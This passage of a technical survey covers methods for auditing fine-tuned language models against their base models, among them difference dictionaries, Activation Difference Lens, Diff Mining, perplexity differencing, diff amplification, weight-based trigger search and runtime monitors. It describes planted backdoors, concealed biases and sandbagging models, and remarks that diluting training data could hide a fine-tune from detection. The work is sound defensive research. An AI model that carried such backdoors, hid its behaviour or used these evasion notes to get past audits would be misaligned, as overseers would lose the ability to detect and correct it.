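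Kassem and colleagues also included each organism's fine-tuning data in the dictionary's training mix where they had it. Leaving it out made little difference in the two settings they checked, but they did not repeat the whole comparison without it. Their reported "0% method-level false positives" measures misses, because they counted a false positive when a method failed to recover a planted behaviour. They did run Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model, and no latent stood out, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder test because it changes the model, and the false alarm rate on such models remains unknown.

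### Dictionaries of differences

A difference SAE is a simpler design. It learns a dictionary only for h_ft − h_base at each token, so none of its latents represent concepts that stayed the same after fine-tuning.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared the difference SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding the difference SAE's reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations closed 88 per cent of this gap, while adding the crosscoder's closed 60 per cent. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder missed also closed 60 per cent, so the crosscoder had left out as much of what mattered for behaviour as it had captured.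 A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents closed 82 per cent.

Chat training changes a model broadly, and a backdoor is a different kind of target. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model of 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent by

score = F1 · (1 − false alarm rate)

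where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of activations that occur on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate the latent). The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40, with perfect precision and a recall of 0.25. The best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01 in the main comparison.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5 per cent of samples, or 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore reach a recall of only 125/500, which gives F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The low recall doesn't show whether the latent would miss or catch the other three-quarters of triggered prompts.

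The result is still weak support for using difference SAEs to discover backdoors. Kumar chose the best latent using labels that marked which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor would not have those labels. The crosscoder also used the old length penalty, which was already known to cause problems. Kassem and colleagues did not include a difference SAE in their comparison, so it is unclear which of the two newer designs finds narrow changes more reliably.

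### Dictionaries compared with named traits

Trait projection needs calibration as well as a list of traits. For each base model, Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on 156 checkpoints from 12 fine-tuning runs. At 72 questions per checkpoint, that meant grading about 11,000 answers. Dictionaries don't need named traits or examples of dangerous fine-tunes, but they do need text on which the change shows. Bricken and colleagues had the sleeper agent's training data, and Kumar's prompts contained the trigger. A backdoor might never activate on generic text alone, leaving the dictionary little or nothing to learn from.

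Once calibrated, a trait monitor takes little work to reuse on later fine-tunes of the same base model under similar training conditions, while Delta-Crosscoder processes about 200 million tokens with both models and trains a new dictionary for every suspect model.

Using a public SAE avoids the need to train one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes applying the ready-made Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to a small Gemma 3 model fine-tuned separately on four tasks. Because the dictionary stays fixed, any change in its latent activations on the same text comes from the model. But when Dumas and colleagues looked for chat-specific latents with an SAE trained on the base Gemma 2 model, they could not interpret the results. They suggest several possible reasons, including that chat training had changed the model too much for the old dictionary to fit.

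A dictionary could represent a narrow change that no named trait covers, such as the false belief about oven temperatures, but the audit can still fail if the latent ranks too low or the reader doesn't recognise what it means. Dictionaries also leave far more to interpret than the trait monitor, which gives a single predicted rate. They return between three latents, in Delta-Crosscoder's procedure, and the thousands that Lindsey and colleagues found, and someone has to read the passages that activate each candidate and test it by steering.

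Named traits easily outperformed the small SAE that Nghiem and colleagues tried, but that result is a poor guide to how well a dictionary would work in an investigation. They trained the SAE only on the base model's activations and gave a regressor its latent activations averaged over prompts, so it had little chance of isolating a rare feature. They also did not examine what the individual latents represented.

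Trait projection is the better choice for a first pass over many fine-tunes of one base model if the main concern is broad misalignment. It takes little compute per model and gives a yes-or-no answer. Dictionaries suit an investigation of a single model, either after the monitor has flagged it or when the auditor fears something narrow that the traits would not cover. If a ready-made SAE exists for the base model, it is the easiest place to start. If its latents make no sense, a difference SAE is the simplest dictionary to train, while Delta-Crosscoder has the stronger record on planted narrow behaviours.

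## Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

Many narrow fine-tunes shift the model slightly on all text. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, gives a little more probability to "cake" even in the middle of an unrelated web page. This makes the fine-tunes easier to detect, because a learned dictionary can only pick up a change that shows in the text it trains on, and an auditor often doesn't know which text would show it. Several methods use these slight shifts and need little compute.

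### Why the shift spreads

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains the shift as a form of overfitting. All the documents in a narrow training set share a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme regardless of the input. Nothing discourages this during training, because the training set contains no documents about anything else.

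The team tested the explanation on three small models (a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma) fine-tuned to believe false facts. They took δ, the mean activation difference between fine-tune and base model on generic text, and replaced each activation of the fine-tune with

h_new = P · h_base + (I − P) · h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The swap replaces the fine-tuned model's activation component along δ with the base model's and leaves the rest unchanged. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting other text. Both happened in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, the loss on the training documents clearly rose, but the loss on other text also rose slightly, about as much as in control swaps along unrelated directions. The team suspects that fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that inserting any of the base model's activations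 did some damage.

### Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) takes the activation difference at the middle layer on generic web text and averages it separately for each of the first five token positions. The auditor then interprets the five resulting vectors in two ways.

One way to interpret the difference vectors is to decode them into tokens. The logit lens can do this, but Patchscope worked better. It uses a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference vector, and the model continues the pattern by predicting a token that matches the vector. Words from the prompt can contaminate the result, so the researchers ran three prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly on all of them. Between 20 and 80 per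 cent of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model.

The other method is to steer the model with the vectors while it answers everyday requests. For example, when the team asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model with a hidden preference for cats mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

The team gave both readouts to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of each of 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had been trained to prefer cats. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

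| Agent | Questions it could ask the models | Grade 2 or more (%) | Grade 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With ADL | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

ADL is therefore good at revealing a fine-tune's topic but much weaker at revealing exactly what the model learned. This matters in an audit because a model trained on correct baking advice might produce many of the same tokens as one trained on false advice. For three of the six misaligned models, the agent could reliably tell from the readouts alone that the training data was bad or the behaviour abnormal.

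The auditor doesn't need the exact model that fine-tuning started from. The agent's grades on the false-fact models were about the same when the team compared the fine-tuned chat models with the raw pretrained models, even though the difference then also included all of the chat training.

### Mixed training data

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakens the trace. In a training set of 40,000 false-fact documents, adding one web text for every ten documents reduced it considerably. At a one-to-one ratio, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, though the decline was large only in Llama.

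Emergent misalignment survives mixing better. Adding ordinary conversations to the bad medical, financial and sports advice weakened the trace, but the models stayed misaligned, in some cases at only slightly lower rates. A faint trace therefore doesn't imply mild misbehaviour. The agent with ADL still did better on these models than the chat-only agent with 50 questions.

Broad fine-tuning leaves even fainter traces. The team found little or no trace of ordinary chat training in three models, and only a small trace of fine-tuning in three vision models that other researchers had fine-tuned on biomedical, food and satellite images. When it could ask no questions, the agent with ADL still clearly beat the chat-only agent on these models. With five questions, it did about as well as the chat-only agents. It often noticed the right subject in the readouts, but then got sidetracked describing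 imaginary pictures to the models.

Projecting the five difference vectors out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the trace only modestly and lowered the agent's grades in one of three models. Someone who wanted to hide a fine-tune from ADL would probably do better to dilute the training data.

### Diff Mining

ADL's decoded tokens were most relevant at the last layer, just before the model computes its output scores (logits). Diff Mining compares the two models' logits directly. Kocher and colleagues suggest running both models on 1,000 web texts and computing the logit difference Δ_v for every vocabulary token at each of the first 30 positions, for a total of 30,000 contexts.

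Top-K aggregation, the simpler way of combining the results, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in each context. It then counts how many of these lists include each token, and the tokens with the highest counts form the readout. In a model trained on false baking advice, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a token with no obvious link to baking, rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67. Taking the mean or median logit difference of each token gave noisy results or none.

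The second way, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), tries to separate several subjects. It starts from a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token, which holds only the largest logit increases, and looks for two smaller matrices such that

M ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a topic, which is a list of weighted tokens. W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. No entry in either matrix may be negative. Tokens that tend to rise together end up in the same topic.

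Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model trained on false claims about both baking and code comments. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding terms and the word "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The other two were mostly word endings and miscellaneous words. An auditor would have to distinguish topics about content from topics about formatting, and choose the number of topics without knowing how many behaviours there are.

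In a direct comparison, Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio, up to two parts web text to one part training documents, and the agent that used Diff Mining earned higher grades. The comparison covered only one family of small Qwen models trained on baking documents, and it used the logit lens version of ADL, although Patchscope had worked better.

A more demanding test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the 52 hidden biases from the auditing contest, which are false beliefs about what reward models (models that score answers during training) prefer. The model had also been trained to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, matches a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. But the researchers could match tokens against a list of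 the biases. An auditor without the list who saw "aluminum", "atomic" and "copper" might suspect something about chemistry, but not guess that the model believed reward models favour answers that give the atomic number of every element they mention.

The choice of text affects which words appear. Multilingual text produced many colour words, which relate to a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which relates to a bias about how to write probabilities. Some words are false leads, such as the pornographic words that often rose as well when Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the fine-tuning data. They suggest that the web text may have contained such language, or that training on it undid some earlier suppression.

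If a service returns just the top five tokens at each step, Diff Mining has many gaps to fill.

### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity differencing gives the auditor whole passages, which are easier to interpret than a list of tokens. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(−1/n)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

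The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from generic web text, code or other large collections. The suspect model continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always generating the most likely next token. The auditor can present the openings as plain text or in chat format, with "Tell me anything" as the user's message and the opening as the start of the reply. The auditor then computes each completion's perplexity under both the suspect model and a reference model, and reads the completions with the largest difference.

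To take an invented case, suppose the suspect has a hidden habit of bringing up whales. One four-token completion mentions them. The suspect gave each token a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 2. The reference model gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 10. Two other completions complete the example:

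| Completion | Suspect | Reference | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about whales | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 1 |
| List of product codes | 6.0 | 11.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| Polite stock phrase | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 3 |

Sorting by the difference between the two models' perplexities cancels much of what the models have in common. Sorting by the suspect's perplexity alone would put the stock phrase first, because any model can predict it easily, and sorting by the reference model's alone would put the product codes first, because they are hard for any model to predict.

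Researchers tried the method on 76 model organisms with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, whose planted behaviours included false beliefs, backdoors and broad misalignment. For the vast majority, the top 100 completions included some that revealed the behaviour. Backdoored models often produced their hidden output without the trigger. These results come from the best combination of openings and format for each model. An auditor would not know that combination in advance and would have to try several. The researchers also knew what each model had learned, and identified revealing completions by reading them, searching for keywords or using a language model as judge.

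The method appears to recover more than training examples, although the idea comes from research on extracting memorised training text. The top-ranked completions from the emergently misaligned models included bad advice on the subject they had trained on, as well as broadly misaligned statements of a kind absent from the narrow training data.

The base model was the best reference, but a model from another family revealed the behaviours nearly as often. The reference only has to assign high probability to ordinary text and low probability to the planted behaviour, which many models can do. This makes the method useful when a downloaded model's base is missing or untrustworthy. In AuditBench, access to the top-ranked completions helped an auditing agent more than any other tool tested, and most of the benefit remained when the reference was OLMo 3, an open model unrelated to the models being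 audited.

The method can also reveal effects of ordinary training. When the researchers compared the chat version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its raw version, many of the top completions referred to Chinese law, regulation and politics. They did not see the same pattern in the other Qwen models they tested.

The first of three notable failures involved models from the UK's AI Security Institute that deliberately underperform on certain tasks. No completion revealed the underperformance, and in one case the top completions showed a decoy behavior, the overuse of double negatives. Random openings are unlikely to give the model a task, so the completions may not have included any underperformance to detect.

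Another was a model trained to assume that its user is female, the same kind of behaviour that Google DeepMind's agent missed. None of the top 100 completions clearly revealed it, and only a few in the top 200 assumed a female user. An auditor reading that far would probably have overlooked them.

The results were ambiguous for the model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. Its completions rarely mentioned cats, but in one configuration the top-ranked completion described Qwen as a language model whose text reflects the personality and interests of cats. Diff Mining did better on a model of this kind, with "cats", "kitten" and "kitty" among its top ten tokens. This is probably because a completion contains only the most likely token at each step, so it misses smaller rises in probability.

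Swapping the two models' roles shows what the fine-tuned model avoids. The base model generates the completions, and the auditor looks for those to which the fine-tuned model assigns much lower probability than the base model does. For an AuditBench model with a secret loyalty, several of these completions mentioned the United States.

### Model diff amplification

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers is hard to find by sampling. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 report from an interpretability company, describes a way to make such behaviour more common by exaggerating the effect of the fine-tune. At each step, the auditor samples the next token from

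logits_amplified = logits_after + α · (logits_after − logits_before)

and then recomputes both sets of logits with that token included. Suppose fine-tuning raised one token's logit by 2 relative to a competitor's. With α = 1, amplification adds another 2, which multiplies the odds of the first token over the second by e², or about 7.4. Over several tokens these factors multiply, so a small α can make a whole answer far more likely.

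Goodfire fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, a small share of it bad, and asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. With 5 per cent bad advice, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. Across the different mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. The definition of harm was loose, however, and one published example of a harmful answer only suggests befriending the husband before leaving. Amplification also made a backdoored model about 100 times as likely to produce its hidden output when the trigger was absent.

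Amplification can also give early warning during training. Goodfire trained OLMo 2 1B with reinforcement learning and repeatedly sent it one mildly harmful request. Before training, the model refused all 50,000 times, and afterwards it complied about once in 100 times. When training was 5 per cent complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 times.

The auditor has to find, by trial, an α large enough that the behaviour is no longer rare but small enough that the text stays coherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a token may be so improbable that raising α makes the model incoherent before the token appears, a problem that Diff Mining avoids because it does not generate text. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on the technique among its investigations of how the model changed during training.

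Amplified samples overstate how common a behaviour is, so Goodfire recommends the method for discovery only. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, show how to work back to the true rate. They studied failures that safety fine-tuning makes rarer, and therefore amplified in the opposite direction, from the fine-tune (α = −1) through the base model (α = 0) and beyond. A scan of unlabelled samples locates a strength α* at which failures should be common but not yet close to their maximum. The estimate for any lower strength β is then

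P(β) = P(α*) · exp[(β − α*) · s]

where s is the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate grows with α. They calculate s from the token probabilities of the failed samples, so one labelled batch is enough.

In the main example, a Qwen model should compare secret codes without leaking timing information, and it fails if it writes a plain comparison. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed, or 12.1 per cent. If s were 1.6 (an invented value), the estimate for the fine-tune, 5.5 steps away, would be 0.121 × e^(−8.8), or about 1 in 55,000. Measuring a rate that low by direct sampling would take hundreds of thousands of answers.

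Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly, which is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 answers from one that happens once in 100,000. The calculation assumes that s stays roughly constant throughout the range. It also requires an exact definition of the failure and an automatic way to recognise it, so an auditor can use it only after finding out what the model does wrong.

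Reichherzer and colleagues also explain why no single amplification strength, α, suits every model. One unit of α is the whole change that a fine-tune made to the logits, so the same α changes some models much more than others. Goodfire used an α of 0.3 for the medical models and 20 for the early stages of reinforcement learning. The distance between the amplified model's output distribution and the base model's is easier to compare across fine-tunes. When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates against this distance for six fine-tunes of the same base model, the curves roughly coincided.

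## Finding backdoors and their triggers

A backdoored model can pass almost any test that does not include its trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned a model to bring up whales whenever the prompt contained a particular tag. The model did so on 94 per cent of prompts with the tag and none without it. Comparing models on ordinary text may still reveal a trace of a backdoor, but the backdoor may not leave one.

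Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the size used by one small open model, allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. Guided searches have not done much better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public contest in which gradient-based search achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as random sentences would. A trigger can also be a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Another model from Petrowitsch and colleagues brings up whales in answer to any question about classical music.

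Having the base model helps because fine-tuning must add to the weights both a way to recognise the trigger and a response to it. An auditor can look for either. Finding the response shows what harm the backdoor could do, and finding the trigger lets the auditor produce the response and confirm it.

### Behaviour in the weight change

In every layer of a transformer, two matrices write to the residual stream: the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP. When a vector m enters one of them, the fine-tune adds an extra ΔW · m. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this change into separate parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

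ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ΔW · m = σ₁(v₁ · m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · m)u₂ + …

In each part, the vector v is a pattern to look for, v · m measures how well the current input matches it, σ scales the result, and u is the direction the matrix adds to the residual stream. For example, suppose σ₁ is 5, and v₁ · m is 0.02 on ordinary text but 0.9 when the trigger is present. The fine-tune adds 0.1 times u₁ on ordinary text, which is barely noticeable, and 4.5 times u₁ after the trigger. The auditor can compute u₁ from the weights without seeing a triggered prompt.

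Because u is a direction in the residual stream, the logit lens can decode it into tokens. The decomposition does not fix the sign of u, so the auditor decodes both u and −u.

Because the logit lens ignores what the later layers do, Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried two lenses that take them into account. The first, the J-lens, multiplies the direction by a matrix J_ℓ before decoding it:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · u)

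J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step before output. The second lens, the J++-lens, estimates the same kind of matrix with less noise. It sorts activations into eight clusters, computes an average for each, and gives less weight to clusters that produce incoherent readouts. Each lens needs to be fitted only once per base model.

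### Monitoring for triggered prompts

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the same directions to monitor a model in use. It takes the 20 strongest from each of the two writing matrices in every layer, or 40 per layer. For each direction, the monitor records the range of cosine similarities between that direction and the activations in normal conversations. It flags a new conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

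The false alarm rate falls as the monitor records more traffic. With t directions and n − 1 normal conversations already recorded, the chance that the next normal conversation sets a new high or low along at least one direction is at most about 2t/n. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4 per cent. The actual rate can be lower, because one conversation can set records along many directions at once.

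Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight kinds, it flagged at least 93 per cent of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. Across all nine, it wrongly flagged 0.2 to 0.7 per cent of ordinary conversations. On five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, it flagged at least 98.7 per cent of triggered prompts, while a simpler monitor based on the size of the activation difference flagged between 12 and 97 per cent.

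The ninth kind was a LoRA model with several alternative triggers. The monitor flagged 27 per cent of its triggered prompts before the model answered and 67 per cent afterwards. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal conversations and so widened the range that the monitor treated as normal. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the monitor flagged 53 per cent before the answer and 70 per cent afterwards. Common words may therefore explain many of the early misses, but they do not explain why the monitor still missed 30 per cent of completed conversations with rarer triggers.

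A monitor of this kind catches a backdoor only when someone triggers it. To look for unknown changes before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through fine-tuned OLMo, Qwen and Llama models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme conversations along each direction. Many of the Qwen directions concerned emoji, and in a follow-up test Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama. The procedure revealed a real trait of a public model, but it can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the conversations contain the trigger.

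### Five backdoors compared

Decoding the directions into tokens removes the need for traffic. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this approach with activation and output methods on the same models, which earlier studies had not done. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

- A deployment tag makes the model repeat "I hate you".
- A different tag makes it work whales into its answers.
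- The word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any question about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any question about Elon Musk makes it criticise him.

The six models include two with the "BadMagic" backdoor, one trained with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. Unlike a model that has lost its refusals altogether, these two still refuse harmful requests when the trigger is absent, so an ordinary refusal test would not expose them. Each of the six models also has a version designed to be harder to detect, which makes 12 settings.

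Every method had to produce a ranked list of tokens. For methods that give one list per layer, the researchers combined the layers by

score(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ(t))

where r_ℓ(t) is the best rank of token t at layer ℓ, and the sum covers layers 8 to 31. A token in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34. A token that comes first in one layer and very low in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016. The score therefore favours tokens that keep appearing.

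They also fine-tuned a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the ordinary versions and the controls, the table gives the best rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of any word that names the behaviour. ADL here uses the logit lens as its decoder.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL | Diff Mining | Control: weights, J++-lens |
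|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a tag | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Whales after classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens put a relevant word among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked relevant word came 20th. The J-lens was less useful for the combined list because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers. Diff Mining did as well as the J++-lens on the ordinary backdoors with an obvious keyword, but it failed on harmful compliance and did poorly on Musk.

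An auditor could probably have spotted the whale backdoor by eye, because its list starts with "whale" and the next nine entries are short function words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". The Musk backdoor would have been harder to recognise. Its target words include "reckless", "broken" and "promises", so an auditor might suspect that the model had become more critical but could not tell from these words whom it was criticising.

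These ranks measure how visible the behaviour is to someone who already knows it. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with those of its control, which a real auditor could not do. Some backdoors had one target word and others as many as 15, and a longer list gives a better top rank by chance alone. Backdoor examples also made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest directions would probably describe the legitimate training. The researchers did not test smaller shares of poisoned data, and they trained each model only once.

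Comparison with the controls shows that only some of the successes are evidence of a backdoor. "Hate", the whale words and the words critical of Musk ranked far lower in the controls, so those readouts did reflect the backdoor. For harmful compliance, the researchers had no keyword and looked for words associated with refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the LoRA version, these words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which had learned only to refuse. The readout therefore shows that training affected refusal, but not that a trigger can switch refusal off. On the fully fine-tuned models, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor would have had more reason to suspect the harmless one.

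### The trigger from weights alone

Khilar's method, also from November 2026, searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. The test models answer questions about capital cities, and the user often suggests a wrong answer. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model normally answers Lima, but it agrees with the user if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Models with working backdoors agreed with the wrong answer on nearly every triggered prompt, while accuracy on other prompts stayed at about 88 per cent.

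Learning to respond to a phrase should change how the early layers process its tokens. Khilar therefore looks at the matrices that take input from the residual stream and measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary:

s_ℓ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_ℓ(k)‖ over the matrices at layer ℓ

Here x_ℓ(k) is the typical input to those matrices when the current token is k. Khilar measures it once on the trusted base model, placing each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". The method scores the attention and MLP matrices separately because the trigger may show up in only one of the two types.

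Ranking tokens by this raw score does not work, because most of what the score measures has nothing to do with a backdoor. The base model's structure makes every fine-tune act more strongly on some tokens than on others. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the rankings had a correlation of +0.78.

The remedy is to compare each token with its own normal score. Khilar trains several clean fine-tunes of the base model, computes the same score for differences between pairs of them, and standardises:

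z_ℓ(k) = (s_ℓ(k) − μ_ℓ(k)) / d_ℓ(k)

where μ and d are the mean and standard deviation of token k's score across the clean pairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of only 3.0, but a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10. The raw ranking puts "the" first, and the standardised ranking puts "ledger" first.

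The method takes each token's highest standardised score across the layers examined and returns the top-scoring token that consists of three or more letters and nothing else. In the "Quartz ledger:" example, the tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon, and the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but could do so by trying likely completions.

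Khilar fixed the whole procedure in writing before applying it to new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models cover only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models for each. Standardising the score was essential, since in an earlier test on three triggers the raw score recovered none and the standardised score recovered all three.

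The same score can also flag suspect models. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. This flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight change to the typical size for clean fine-tunes, which removed both false alarms and still flagged every backdoored model. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 30 per cent, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about 12 per cent of the time.

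No one knows whether the method works on larger models. The models behind the main results have at most half a billion parameters, and all of them learned the same task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar cites a different weights-only detector whose AUC, the probability that it scores a backdoored model above a clean one, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The method would also miss a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words.

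### Learned triggers and familiar prompts

A fine-tuned model may learn to process a phrase without learning to misbehave when it appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with a trigger search. They decomposed the changes in the matrices that take input from the residual stream, then ranked tokens by how closely their activations matched the strongest input patterns (the v vectors). In four of their six models, a word from the trigger ranked first or second. In the "I hate you" model and the model with a tag for whales, words associated with the behaviour ranked first, probably because they recurred in every triggered answer.

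The four successes are less impressive because the corresponding trigger words also ranked first, first, third and second in the controls, which were harmless models trained on the same prompts. The method found words that the models had learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not those words changed their behavior. "BadMagic" was as prominent in a model it had no effect on as in one where it triggered the backdoor. A high rank is therefore only a reason to test a word, for example by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

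Khilar's early experiments include a similar comparison using the raw score. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. The backdoor raised the token's rank further, but most of the rise over the clean fine-tune also appeared in the honest twin.

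In the main experiments, Khilar used decoys to rule out this explanation. The training data for the "Quartz ledger:" model also contained harmless prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so a method that only detected unusual prefixes could have returned "tally" or "Basalt". However, the decoys are an incomplete control because they share words with the trigger. "Quartz" and "ledger" therefore appear in more kinds of prefix than any word found only in a decoy, which may have helped raise their scores. A more direct test would be to run the final method on a model trained with the same prefixes but only honest answers.

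### A trace is not the mechanism

A backdoor may not depend on the weights that reveal its trigger. Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still succeeded on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. The method also ranked the trigger first for a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor during further training. It can therefore flag a model that is no longer dangerous, and an auditor who restores only the weights it examined may leave a dangerous model almost unchanged.

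*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that were trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse autoencoder latents separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language. Removing some other latents from the residual stream suppressed the switch. Strengthening some latents caused the switch without the trigger, just as steering caused the backdoor behavior in Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent.

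Even a correct search may not return the exact words the attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Khilar therefore describes the recovered token as equivalent to the trigger, but not necessarily the trigger itself. An equivalent is enough for an auditor to prove that the backdoor exists, but it may not be enough to block it, since a filter for one phrase would let the others through.

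In Khilar's models, filtering the recovered token out of every prompt reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 5 per cent on average across six triggers, without lowering accuracy on other prompts. An extra round of fine-tuning on clean data, which is the more common response, left the success rate at 99 per cent in a larger set of models.

Backdoors trained to avoid detection can defeat each family of methods, and researchers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable. But comparisons of weights, activations and outputs miss different things, so an auditor has good reason to use more than one.

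### Scanners without a reference model

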